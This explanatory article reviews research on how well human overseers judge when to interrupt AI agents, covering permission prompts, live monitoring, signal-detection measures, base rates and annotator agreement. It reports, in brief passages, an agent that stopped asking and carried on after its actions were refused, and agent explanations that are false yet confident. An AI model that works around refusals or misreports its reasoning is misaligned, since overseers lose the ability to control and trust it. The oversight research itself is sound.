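# How accurately human overseers judge when to interrupt an AI agent

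## The human overseer's task

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, opening web pages and sending messages. A mistake by an agent may delete files or send a message to a stranger, rather than just give the user a wrong answer as a chatbot's mistake would. The companies that sell agents therefore usually give a person some way to refuse an action or stop the run. This person is the overseer, and is often the user who set the task rather than a trained supervisor. Most studies that measure whether overseers stop agents at the right moments date from 2026.

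### One run, step by step

Agents work in a loop. In *Agent loop*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the user's request, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is complete. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a similar loop at the core of OpenAI's coding agent.

A wholesaler might ask an agent to raise every price in the catalogue by 3% and email the new list to current customers. The agent lists the files in a folder, opens the price spreadsheet, writes a short script that multiplies the figures by 1.03, runs it, and opens the spreadsheet again to check the result. Then it searches the address book, drafts an email, attaches the file and sends it. But the script might also multiply the column of customer discounts, and the address search might return all 4,000 contacts the firm has ever stored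 instead of its 200 current customers. The wholesaler could repair the spreadsheet from a backup but could not recall the email.

Partly because of that difference, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring a person's approval for deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which included close to a million tool calls from customers' software, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

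As it works, the agent records its steps and stated reasons in a trace that the overseer can read. The wholesaler's trace would include the file names, the script, the address search and its 4,000 results, and some remarks on why the agent took each step. In a survey of 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 67.0% said they check the reasoning trace or logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut that reading short or skip it because they are short of time, tired, or faced with too much to read. The stated reasons can also be wrong. One of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that about a tenth of the agent's explanations are false, and added that it sounds confident even then.

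A permission prompt is a request to allow or deny one action before it runs. In the wholesaler's case, a box would show the command that starts the script, and the agent would wait for the overseer to click. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required approval by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, an automated classifier has by default checked each action instead in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

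### Three positions for an overseer

An overseer who approves each action beforehand can prevent a step completely by refusing it, so this is the best point at which to stop the email. But the overseer lacks context. The prompt for the script shows a command, and the overseer has to work out what it will do to the discount column. The prompt for the email may show the name of a mailing list but not the number of recipients, because the mistake happened two steps earlier. A refusal also blocks only one action, and the agent can look for another way to achieve the same end. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

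Some products ease these limits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists previewing the whole plan as a separate mechanism from confirming single steps; a preview gives the overseer more context but less detail than step-by-step confirmation. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change an action's parameters before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The same document describes OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator switches to a "watch mode" that requires the user's active supervision.

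Watch mode belongs to the second position, watching live with the power to stop. The watcher sees the steps in order and can notice problems that no single prompt would reveal, such as an address search that returns twenty times too many names. But the watcher has to act on that result before the agent sends the email, because stopping the agent doesn't undo steps it has already taken. How demanding this is depends on how long the agent runs. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, the work done before the agent stops or the user stops it, lasts around 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest turns, one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes. People stop paying attention during such long turns. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers for *The Work Behind Delegation*. The developers distinguished monitoring from waiting, in which the overseer plans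 another task or watches YouTube while the agent runs.

It is unclear how common it is for people to watch an agent as it works. Dhanorkar and colleagues found it rare. Most of their 17 developers never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the others glanced at it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, they spoke to the researchers in the summer of 2025, and they tended to give the agent small tasks that finished quickly. The survey item also fits anyone who steps in now and then, however little they watch in between. Usage data suggest that people move towards this way of working as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, while the share of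 sessions in which users automatically approve every action rises from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching and intervening, but acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

The remaining position is to review the finished work. The reviewer can run tests on it and take as long as the schedule permits. In the survey, 52.3% of respondents check the agent's work at the end, and answers overlapped, so many people combine positions. Review can stop only mistakes that have not yet taken effect. The wholesaler can keep the faulty price list off the website but learns about the email too late. Review works better for programmers than for most people, because they can test and compare code before they release it.

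Controlled studies of oversight have concentrated on checking outputs, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out, so it matters how far their results apply to interruption. Both tasks require a person to recognise that something is wrong, so poor review suggests poor live oversight of the same fault. A wholesaler who cannot find the inflated discounts in the finished spreadsheet would be unlikely to spot them while the script scrolled past. Good review is weaker evidence of good live oversight, because the reviewer knows how the run ended and never has to guess whether an odd, half-finished step will turn out fine. Some faults also appear only during the run. For example, an agent could copy the customer list to a public site, remove the copy, and still deliver a correct spreadsheet.

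Reviewing work also doesn't guarantee effective oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 participants, distinguishes perceived oversight (how sufficient people believe their checking was) from behavioural oversight (what they did) and effective oversight (whether their checking could expose a defect). Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The same distinction applies to someone who clicks through permission prompts.

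### What counts as an interruption

An interruption is any act by which the overseer halts, refuses or takes over what the agent is doing. Much of the older research is instead about overriding recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, an AI tool that marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist also reads the scan and may overrule the tool, and treatment waits for a human decision. A running agent, by contrast, keeps working unless the overseer steps in. With a permission prompt, the agent does wait for a decision, but the overseer is judging one step of an unfinished task.

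Rating an answer afterwards is further removed from interrupting an agent, because the work is already finished and the rater doesn't have to decide when to stop it. Ratings can show whether people recognise bad work, but not whether or when they would have halted it.

People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with failure, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many failures they caught. In a sample of half a million interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements.

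When the question is whether the agent was going wrong, an overseer can err in two ways. A missed failure is a case where the overseer should have interrupted the agent but did not. For example, the email goes out to 4,000 people, whether or not the wholesaler is watching. A false stop is an interruption of an agent that was acting acceptably. For example, the wholesaler halts the run in alarm when the agent opens an unfamiliar file, but the file is a list of product codes that the agent needed. A false stop can waste a whole run. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent that has gone off course does not get back on track when redirected, so the only remedy is to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A person who stops a sound run may have to do the same unnecessarily.

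A measure of an overseer's accuracy has to count both missed failures and false stops, because reducing one can increase the other. An overseer can avoid missing any failure by refusing everything, which also stops all useful work, or avoid false stops by approving everything. Knowing that an overseer caught nine failures in ten is therefore of little use without knowing how much good work the same person halted.

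### Monitoring and intervening

Two processes underlie either error, and each can go wrong separately. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while they run, to reduce risk. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a loop in a framework that grew out of the same seminar. The overseer monitors the task, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, and decides whether to intervene. Whatever the overseer does changes the task, and monitoring starts again.

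In this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer be able to act, which takes authority and willingness as well as skill, and that a workable intervention exist at that moment. The misdirected email could be sent if any one of these conditions failed. The trace might not have displayed the number of recipients, or the wholesaler might have missed it on line 30 of 40. A temporary assistant might have read the number without knowing that 4,000 was too many, or known it but felt no right to halt the boss's agent. Even if everyone understood the problem, the stop button might have taken effect a second after the email was sent.

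All five stories end in the same missed failure, but each needs a different remedy. A clearer trace, for example, would not help the assistant who is afraid to press the button. Gaube and colleagues warn in particular against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The interviewee who noticed the problem, understood it and acted was close to that position, because the agent worked around the interviewee's refusals.

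One person may fill several of the framework's roles. In a hospital, a senior radiologist can audit the colleague who uses the tool, but the user of a personal agent usually has no such colleague. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this user must grant permissions, check accuracy, judge safety and foresee consequences while pursuing a goal with the agent. Oversight also has slower layers, in which developers study patterns over many runs and retrain or redesign the system. Interruption belongs to the real-time layer, where a person can still stop one run before it does harm.

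### Where the evidence comes from

Experimenters can count missed failures only if they know where the failures are, so they plant them. In the largest such study of permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded who approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. Because the experimenters knew the right response, they could compute a catch rate, the share of real failures that overseers interrupt.

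This design has its own distortions. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at stake, or unusually careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Planting one danger per session fixes the base rate, the share of overseen actions that are failures, and real sessions may contain far fewer. To measure false stops, the experimenters must also score responses to the harmless prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in its announcement of the automated check that replaced the prompts.

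Usage data, by contrast, come from very large numbers of people doing their own work, but nobody has marked which runs should have been stopped. Anthropic reports that the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. On its own, this fall is equally consistent with better agents and less attentive overseers. The company also reports that success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the first explanation, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and the records of complete sessions come almost entirely from software work.

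Interviews and surveys show how people organize their oversight and what they believe about it, but they are a poor way to measure error rates. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the people interviewed at length said they understood it only partly or not at all.

Agent studies still offer little evidence on long periods of monitoring, rare failures and decisions made under time pressure, and the better evidence comes from drivers and operators of other machines. Park and colleagues based their account of coding agents on Thomas Sheridan's model of supervisory control, which describes how people plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn when they direct autopilots and industrial robots. One working group at Dagstuhl called the human problems of overseeing AI "old human factors wine in a new bottle".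 That description fits the problem of attention, since a person's concentration fades whether they are watching a radar sweep or a list of commands. It fits the problem of recognizing errors less well, because an agent chooses its own way to the goal. When an autopilot departs from the course a human has set, that is an error, but an agent's overseer has to decide whether an unexpected step is a mistake or just a route that nobody had thought of.

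## Measuring whether an interruption was right

Missed failures and false stops are two of the four outcomes when an overseer decides whether to interrupt an agent. The others are catches, in which the overseer interrupts a real failure, and correct non-interventions, in which the overseer leaves acceptable work alone.

The catch rate and the false-stop rate together summarise all four outcomes. The false-stop rate is the share of acceptable actions or runs that the overseer interrupts. The other two rates follow from these, since an overseer who catches 76% of failures misses 24%.

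Experimenters have to say whether they are counting single actions or whole runs. An overseer who wrongly refuses only one in a hundred acceptable actions would interrupt about a third of acceptable 40-step runs, if the errors are independent. Someone other than the overseer also has to decide which cases were failures, which is hard when reviewers disagree about what an agent should be allowed to do.

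### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying oversight with signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. The theory separates how well people detect errors from how readily they report them.

The theory treats evidence of trouble as a matter of degree, since an acceptable action can look more suspicious than a dangerous one. If all of an agent's actions are placed on a scale of how suspicious they look to one overseer, the acceptable actions form a bell curve towards the low end, and the failures form another towards the high end that overlaps the first. The overseer stops every action above some point on the scale. Stopping a failure is a catch, and stopping an acceptable action is a false stop.

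Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. An overseer with a d′ of zero can't tell failures from acceptable actions. The criterion, written c, is the position of the stopping point relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the overseer wants a lot of evidence before stopping, and a negative c means that the overseer stops readily. Moving the stopping point raises or lowers both rates together. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that people judging uncertain signals can't reduce their misses without raising more false alarms. Only higher sensitivity improves both rates at once.

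If the two curves have the same spread, both quantities follow from the two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard reference for the calculations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-stop rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An overseer who catches 84% of failures and stops 16% of acceptable actions therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

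Suppose this overseer's catch rate falls to 69% during the afternoon. Sensitivity may have dropped to 1, in which case the false-stop rate will have risen to 31%. Or the overseer may be as sensitive as before but want more evidence, with a c of 0.5, and the false-stop rate will have fallen to 7%. The catch rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this argument about research on sustained attention in *Beyond detection rate*, and add that knowing both rates may not be enough. If an overseer already makes almost no false stops, the false-stop rate can hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

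A catch rate doesn't show how often an overseer rejects correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models oversee an assistant by accepting or rejecting its restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations, regardless of how much the assistant wrote about its checks. But as that account grew more detailed, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion. That is plausible, though with a catch rate so close to 100%, a moderate loss of sensitivity would be hard to see.

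Studies may also define a "hit" differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which uses the same two measures, defines a hit as accepting correct advice from an AI and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Scoring approvals instead of refusals leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader who overlooked the definition would mistake a trusting overseer for a suspicious one.

### A worked example

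In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions. Some volunteers saw a plain prompt with a short description of the action. Others saw an organised display that also gave the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the combined effect of the action. The counts below come from the paper's results, restated as refusals instead of approvals, and the last four rows are calculated from them.

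| | Plain prompt | Organised display |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 54 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 10 of 120 | 17 of 120 |
| Catch rate | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| False-stop rate | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.19 |

For the plain prompt, z(45.0%) is −0.126 and z(8.3%) is −1.383. Their difference, d′, is 1.257. Their sum is −1.509, and multiplying it by −½ gives a c of 0.75.

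People with the organised display were better at telling unsafe requests from acceptable ones (higher sensitivity), and they were also readier to refuse. Together these changes raised the catch rate by 31 points, but the share due to each depends on what is held constant. If the false-stop rate had stayed at 8.3%, the higher sensitivity would have raised the catch rate from 45% to 65%. That attributes 20 points to sensitivity and the other 11 to a greater readiness to refuse, which also stopped more acceptable requests. If response bias (c) had stayed at 0.75 instead, the catch rate would have reached only 55%, because some of the extra sensitivity would have reduced the false-stop rate to 5%. Either way, judging the display by the catch rate alone would overestimate how much it helped people to recognise danger.

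These figures illustrate the method but don't estimate anyone's sensitivity, because they pool the decisions of 20 people per display. Pooling distorts d′ when people differ in their criteria. For example, if two overseers both have a d′ of 2, but one is cautious (c = −1) and the other permissive (c = 1), their pooled decisions catch 74% of failures and stop 26% of acceptable actions, which gives a d′ of only 1.28.

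Calculating d′ for each person wouldn't solve the problem, since each volunteer judged only six unsafe and six acceptable requests. Anyone who caught all six unsafe requests would have a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count of refusals and one case to each total. A perfect volunteer would then get a d′ of 2.93, which mostly reflects the small number of requests. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model to compare approval rates, allowing for differences between volunteers and between scenarios. They did not calculate d′ or c.

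### How much evidence to require

Nothing in d′ or c shows whether an overseer was too ready to stop or not ready enough. That depends on how common failures are and what each kind of error costs. Let p be the base rate. For a given piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the action is a failure than if it is acceptable. Stopping pays when the expected saving from preventing a failure exceeds the expected loss from halting good work, which happens when the likelihood ratio is above

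β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false stop / cost of a missed failure]

Each cost is the difference in outcome between the right and wrong responses to the same action. The cost of a missed failure, for example, is how much worse off the wholesaler is if the faulty email goes out than if it doesn't. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives the general formula and the corresponding criterion, c* = ln β* / d′, in a model of operators who authorise or abort an autonomous weapon's attacks. The version here replaces targets with failures and attacks with stops.

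The volunteers' decisions imply a pooled threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 with the plain prompt and about 1.4 with the organised display. Half of the requests were unsafe, so a threshold of 2.6 would have been best if refusing an acceptable request were 2.6 times as bad as allowing a forbidden one. Few users would weigh the errors that way. The volunteers may have expected fewer unsafe requests, since the same threshold is right for someone who considers the errors equally bad and expects 28% of requests to be unsafe. They may also not have been weighing how bad each error was at all. Lynn and colleagues note that people in detection experiments don't easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs.

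The formula also implies that a false stop can be a good decision. If a misdirected mailing would cost the wholesaler 49 times as much as a needless delay, the wholesaler should refuse whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 2%. Refusing requests just above that level is right even though about 49 in 50 of those refusals will be false stops.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes a separate measure for judging a single decision after an accident. It compares the expected value of the person's action with that of the best available action, using only the information the person had at the time. The score is 1 if the person chose the best action and falls towards zero as the choice gets worse. An inquiry into one incident needs this kind of measure because the outcome can depend on luck. Estimating how much protection an overseer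 provides, however, requires counting outcomes over many cases.

### When failures are rare

Half of the requests in the approval study were unsafe. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, an overseer who stopped actions at the rates measured with the organised display would stop about 758 of the 1,000 dangerous actions in every million. The overseer would also stop 14.2% of the 999,000 acceptable actions, or roughly 141,500, so only about one stop in 190 would be justified.

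At the plain prompt's rates, almost exactly the same proportion of stops would be justified, one in 186. The overseer would stop far fewer acceptable actions, about 83,000, but would catch only 450 of the dangerous ones. So the share of justified stops doesn't show that one overseer misses more than twice as many dangerous actions as the other.

The false-stop rate would have to fall from 14.2% to less than 0.08% for half of the stops to be justified at this base rate, assuming the catch rate stayed at 75.8%. That requires a d′ of about 3.9, more than twice that of the organised display. Most stops would therefore still be unjustified after a modest improvement in what people can see.

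Whether so many false stops are worthwhile depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false stop. If the two are equally bad, the best policy at this base rate and a d′ of 1.77 is to stop almost nothing, which would catch about one failure in 750. People using the organised display were as ready to stop the agent as they should be if a missed failure were about 720 times as bad as a false stop. That ratio may be reasonable for an action that could wipe a company's records, but hardly for one that could misname a file.

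These calculations assume that people would keep the same rates when danger is rare, which is doubtful. Hossain and colleagues warn that real reviewers may behave differently when they rarely see a violation, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

### Stopping in time

The catch rate should count a stop that comes after the harm as a miss, even if the overseer correctly recognised the failure. Gaube and colleagues note that the delay between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do. Suppose an agent starts to overwrite a customer database 12 seconds after a wrong file name appears in the trace. If the overseer takes eight seconds to notice the name and three to decide, and the stop takes another two to work, it comes one second too late.

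Permission prompts mostly avoid this problem because the agent waits for an answer before acting. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the agent copied forbidden data into a report before asking to send the report to an auditor. The overseer could still prevent a leak by refusing, because the data hadn't left the company. Refusing would have been too late if the copying itself had exposed the data.

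When an overseer watches a live run, the criterion also affects when they step in. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering evidence until it is strong enough to justify intervening. An overseer who demands more evidence will make fewer false stops but will tend to stop later, after more damage has happened. Basic signal detection theory doesn't represent this trade-off, and Skinner and Giesbrecht acknowledge that it offers no clear interpretation of response times.

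Counting late stops as misses makes d′ depend on how quickly people act as well as on whether they recognise a failure. If a third of the 91 refusals with the organised display had come too late, the catch rate would fall to about 51% and d′ from 1.77 to about 1.09, even though people recognised just as many unsafe requests. Studies of live oversight should report both how many failures people recognised and how many they stopped in time. Where harm builds up gradually, as when an agent deletes a thousand files one by one, studies should also specify how much damage can occur before a stop counts as a miss.

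Stops can also come too early to classify. If an overseer halts a run at step 3, no one can see whether it would have failed at step 30. An overseer might also stop a faulty run because of some harmless detail, and an experimenter who doesn't check the reasons for stops will count some of these lucky ones as catches. Chen and colleagues checked the reasons for each rejection and found that in 98% of the catches, the AI overseer named the requirement that the recommendation actually violated.

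### Accuracy, approval rates and confidence

Many studies report overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, but this depends on how common dangerous actions are. Accuracy was 68.3% with the plain prompt and 80.8% with the organised display. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same error rates would give 91.6% with the plain prompt and 85.8% with the organised display, reversing the ranking. Someone who approved every action would then be 99.9% accurate.

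Approval rates are even less informative. The volunteers approved 73% of all requests with the plain prompt and 55% with the organised display. Someone who refused 45% of requests at random would also approve 55%, with a d′ of zero. Companies can easily collect such rates from their products, but can't interpret them without knowing which actions deserved approval. For example, experienced users of Claude Code may interrupt more often than new ones because they see more problems or because they have a lower threshold for interrupting. Even the approval rate for unsafe requests is a poor measure by itself, so Hossain and colleagues report it alongside the approval rate for acceptable ones.

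People can be confident and wrong, so their confidence is not a reliable substitute for checking their decisions against an answer key. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which an interface that helped people find errors in agent traces faster also increased their false confidence. Their own study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and whether the decision was right. Lower scores are better, and the score was 0.210 with the plain prompt and 0.143 with the organised display.

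Most of that improvement came from people with the organised display being right more often, rather than from better self-knowledge. Someone who was right 68.3% of the time and stated 68.3% confidence in every decision would score 0.217, barely worse than people did with the plain prompt. The equivalent score for the organised display is 0.155. In both groups, people's confidence did little to distinguish correct decisions from mistakes.

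## How far people agree on when to interrupt

Measuring catch rates and false-stop rates requires an answer key, a list of the moments that called for an interruption. Experimenters who plant dangerous actions write the key themselves. For a run without planted actions, the obvious method is to have several people mark those moments independently. If their marks differ, an overseer who disagrees with one person's marks hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

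### Three annotators and one coding run

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three annotators separately label a run in which an agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy software library. All three used the same written rubric, which listed three kinds of intervention. "Pause" meant the agent should halt, for example because it was about to repeat a failing strategy or do something destructive. "Reflect" meant it should step back and consider alternatives, and "clarify" meant it should spell out what was unclear before going on. The rubric specified that interventions should be the exception.

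The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Six actions got flags from two annotators, and none got flags from all three. We can't conclude much from the lack of a unanimous flag alone, because people flagging so few actions at random would rarely all pick the same one. A better test is to compare how often they agreed across all their verdicts with how often they would agree by chance.

Raw percentages are misleading here because most actions drew no flag from anyone. Annotators A and B, as Modgil calls them, gave the same verdict on 86% of the actions, but mostly because neither saw a reason to intervene. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

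κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would match if each kept their own number of flags but placed them at random. For A and B it is 78%, so κ is (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.35. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. κ is 0.09 for A and C, and −0.18 for B and C, who never flagged the same action.

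Krippendorff's α (alpha) has the same scale but can measure agreement among more than two people. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. On average, two annotators disagreed on 27.4% of the actions and would be expected to disagree on 28.7% by chance, which gives an α of 0.047. Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

With so little agreement, an overseer's score depends on whose flags are treated as correct. If B is the overseer and A's flags are treated as correct, B catches three of eight failures and stops 6% of the acceptable actions, for a d′ of about 1.2. If C's flags are used instead, B catches none of 15 failures and stops 15% of the acceptable actions, which is worse than guessing.

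These results come from one run, and with so few flags α is imprecise. It would have risen to 0.13 if B had placed two flags on actions that C had also marked. Exact matching is also strict. It counts one person's flag on action 42 and another's on action 44 as a disagreement, although a user might not care which of the two came first. Modgil notes that people broadly agreed on a troubled stretch between about actions 29 and 50. But they didn't agree on what to do about it. The label closest to an actual interruption was a pause, which A chose for four actions, B for one and C for none.

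The instructions also mattered. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, apparently describing each step rather than judging whether it needed intervention. Modgil discarded those labels and asked the annotator to start again with clearer instructions.

Modgil has since published an erratum about a different part of the paper, which tested software that triggered interventions by modelling the agent's "frustration". In those tests, the modelled frustration could not fade and the software could not register signs of recovery, so its readings were not evidence that the agents failed to recover. The erratum does not affect the annotators' results, because they did not use the software.

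The agent eventually fixed the bug, so someone who cares only about the outcome could call all 29 flags unnecessary. Someone paying for the agent's time might have welcomed several of them.

### Explicit rules and whole episodes

People agree far more when a rule defines the failure. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave agents one-line tasks, such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace with three items. The agent could act or ask one question. Asking which draft to ship was correct if two were addressed to Sam, but a failure if only one was. A program with access to the right answer decided whether a supervisor should have intervened.

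An independent annotator judged 60 complete episodes without access to the right answers and agreed with the program at κ = 0.90. The annotator and the first author, who judged the same episodes, agreed at 0.97. In a separate set of 60, agreement with the program was 0.79 at first and 0.92 after the researchers corrected three verdicts that the annotator had entered by pressing the wrong key.

Modgil's annotators also had a rubric, but they had to decide for themselves when an agent was "grinding" or "confused", and to choose among 56 steps of a long run in which the agent struggled without finishing. Zavattari and colleagues' annotators gave one verdict on each short episode, and the task determined the correct verdict. They still disagreed on some episodes, all involving questions that offered the user a spurious option, a defect that the rule did not cover. The high κ shows that people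 can apply a clear rule consistently, but not that they would agree about a long run without one.

Other studies fall between these extremes. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had three computer-science students decide whether an agent should take a proposed action, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. The students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, even though each was short and self-contained. They often disagreed about how much authority an instruction gives. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or only to report calendar conflicts, and in both the agent proposes moving the meeting. Across 12 such pairs, 81% of votes were for going ahead when the user had requested the action, and 53% were still for going ahead when the user had asked for something narrower.

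In several studies, people reviewed runs that they knew had failed and marked the step that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected these labels for customer-service and coding agents, *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) for coding agents, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) for teams of agents. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators instead judged whether an agent operating a computer had completed its whole task.

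| Study | What people judged | Agreement (κ or α) |
|---|---|---|
| Modgil | Whether each step of a coding run called for intervention | 0.05 |
| Pochampally | Whether an agent should take a described action without asking | 0.54 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Which step caused a known failure (teams of agents) | 0.64 |
| Qi and colleagues | Which step caused a known failure | 0.67 (coding), 0.91 (customer service) |
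| Wang and colleagues | Which step caused a known failure (coding) | 0.78 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether a run completed its task | 0.77–0.88 |
| Zavattari and colleagues | Whether a short episode broke an explicit rule | 0.90 (with the rule) |

People can agree fairly well on which step ruined a long run once they know that something did, but a live overseer doesn't have that knowledge. The table therefore suggests that having to judge single steps only partly explains why people disagree about when to interrupt. The high figures are also partly due to selection, since Wang and colleagues kept only 102 of 500 runs after dropping those with ambiguous tasks or more than one failed test.

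### Mistakes that don't need a stop

Even when people agree that a step was a mistake, it may not be right to stop the agent there. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 331 errors besides the ones that caused the failures, and the agents later repaired 62% of them without help. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) therefore counts an intervention as needed only if it would make the agent more likely to complete the task than leaving it alone would.

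A run may also have no single moment at which it goes wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents many times from successive steps of 47 failed runs to measure how the chance of success changed. In 17 runs, at least half of the loss came in one sudden drop. In the other 30, the chance declined gradually over several steps. A software engineer had marked the first mistake in some of these runs. The researchers tested ten of the marked steps, and at five of them the chance of success had not fallen. This small sample suggests that the first visible mistake is often not the point at which a run turns towards failure.

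One response is to score overseers against a window of time instead of a single moment. In *PASTABench* (2026), the window opens at the first clear sign of risk and closes just before the harm becomes irreversible. In the wholesaler's case, it would open when the address search returns 4,000 names and close just before the email goes out. Small differences in timing within the window then don't affect the score, but someone still has to decide what counts as a clear sign, and *PASTABench* uses a language model for that.

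### Replaying the run

Counterfactual replay compares the results of a task with and without the interruption, so nobody has to be asked for an opinion. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents pay refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The software can restore the exact state before any action. It then substitutes the overseer's replacement action and lets the same agent continue alone, five times. Because an agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway, the software also runs it five times from the same point with its original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention.

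In one failed run, the only fault was in an email to a customer. Canale and Soulis asked 13 AI models to repair the run by changing one action. Seven of them wrote replacement emails that each led the agent to succeed in all five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email. Another model changed a refund one step before the email, and success fell from three attempts in five to none.

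In a separate test of live oversight, AI supervisors saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure, and the gain on these measures the damage prevented. The other 25 were heading for success, so interventions in them show how often a supervisor disturbed good work. Canale and Soulis also subtracted five points for every intervention, a conventional penalty for the interruption itself.

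Each of the five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, a catch rate of 95% or more, but their interventions raised the success rate by between 31 and 46 points. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run but raised the success rate the least. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. When the same model saw the whole run and knew the run had failed, it raised the success rate by 45 points, which is another reason not to treat judgements made in hindsight as a guide to live oversight.

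The supervisors also intervened in one to eight of the 25 good runs, with almost no effect on success, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. That may be true only in this environment. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports automatic interventions that made runs fail when the agent was about to succeed, nearly always at the first or second step.

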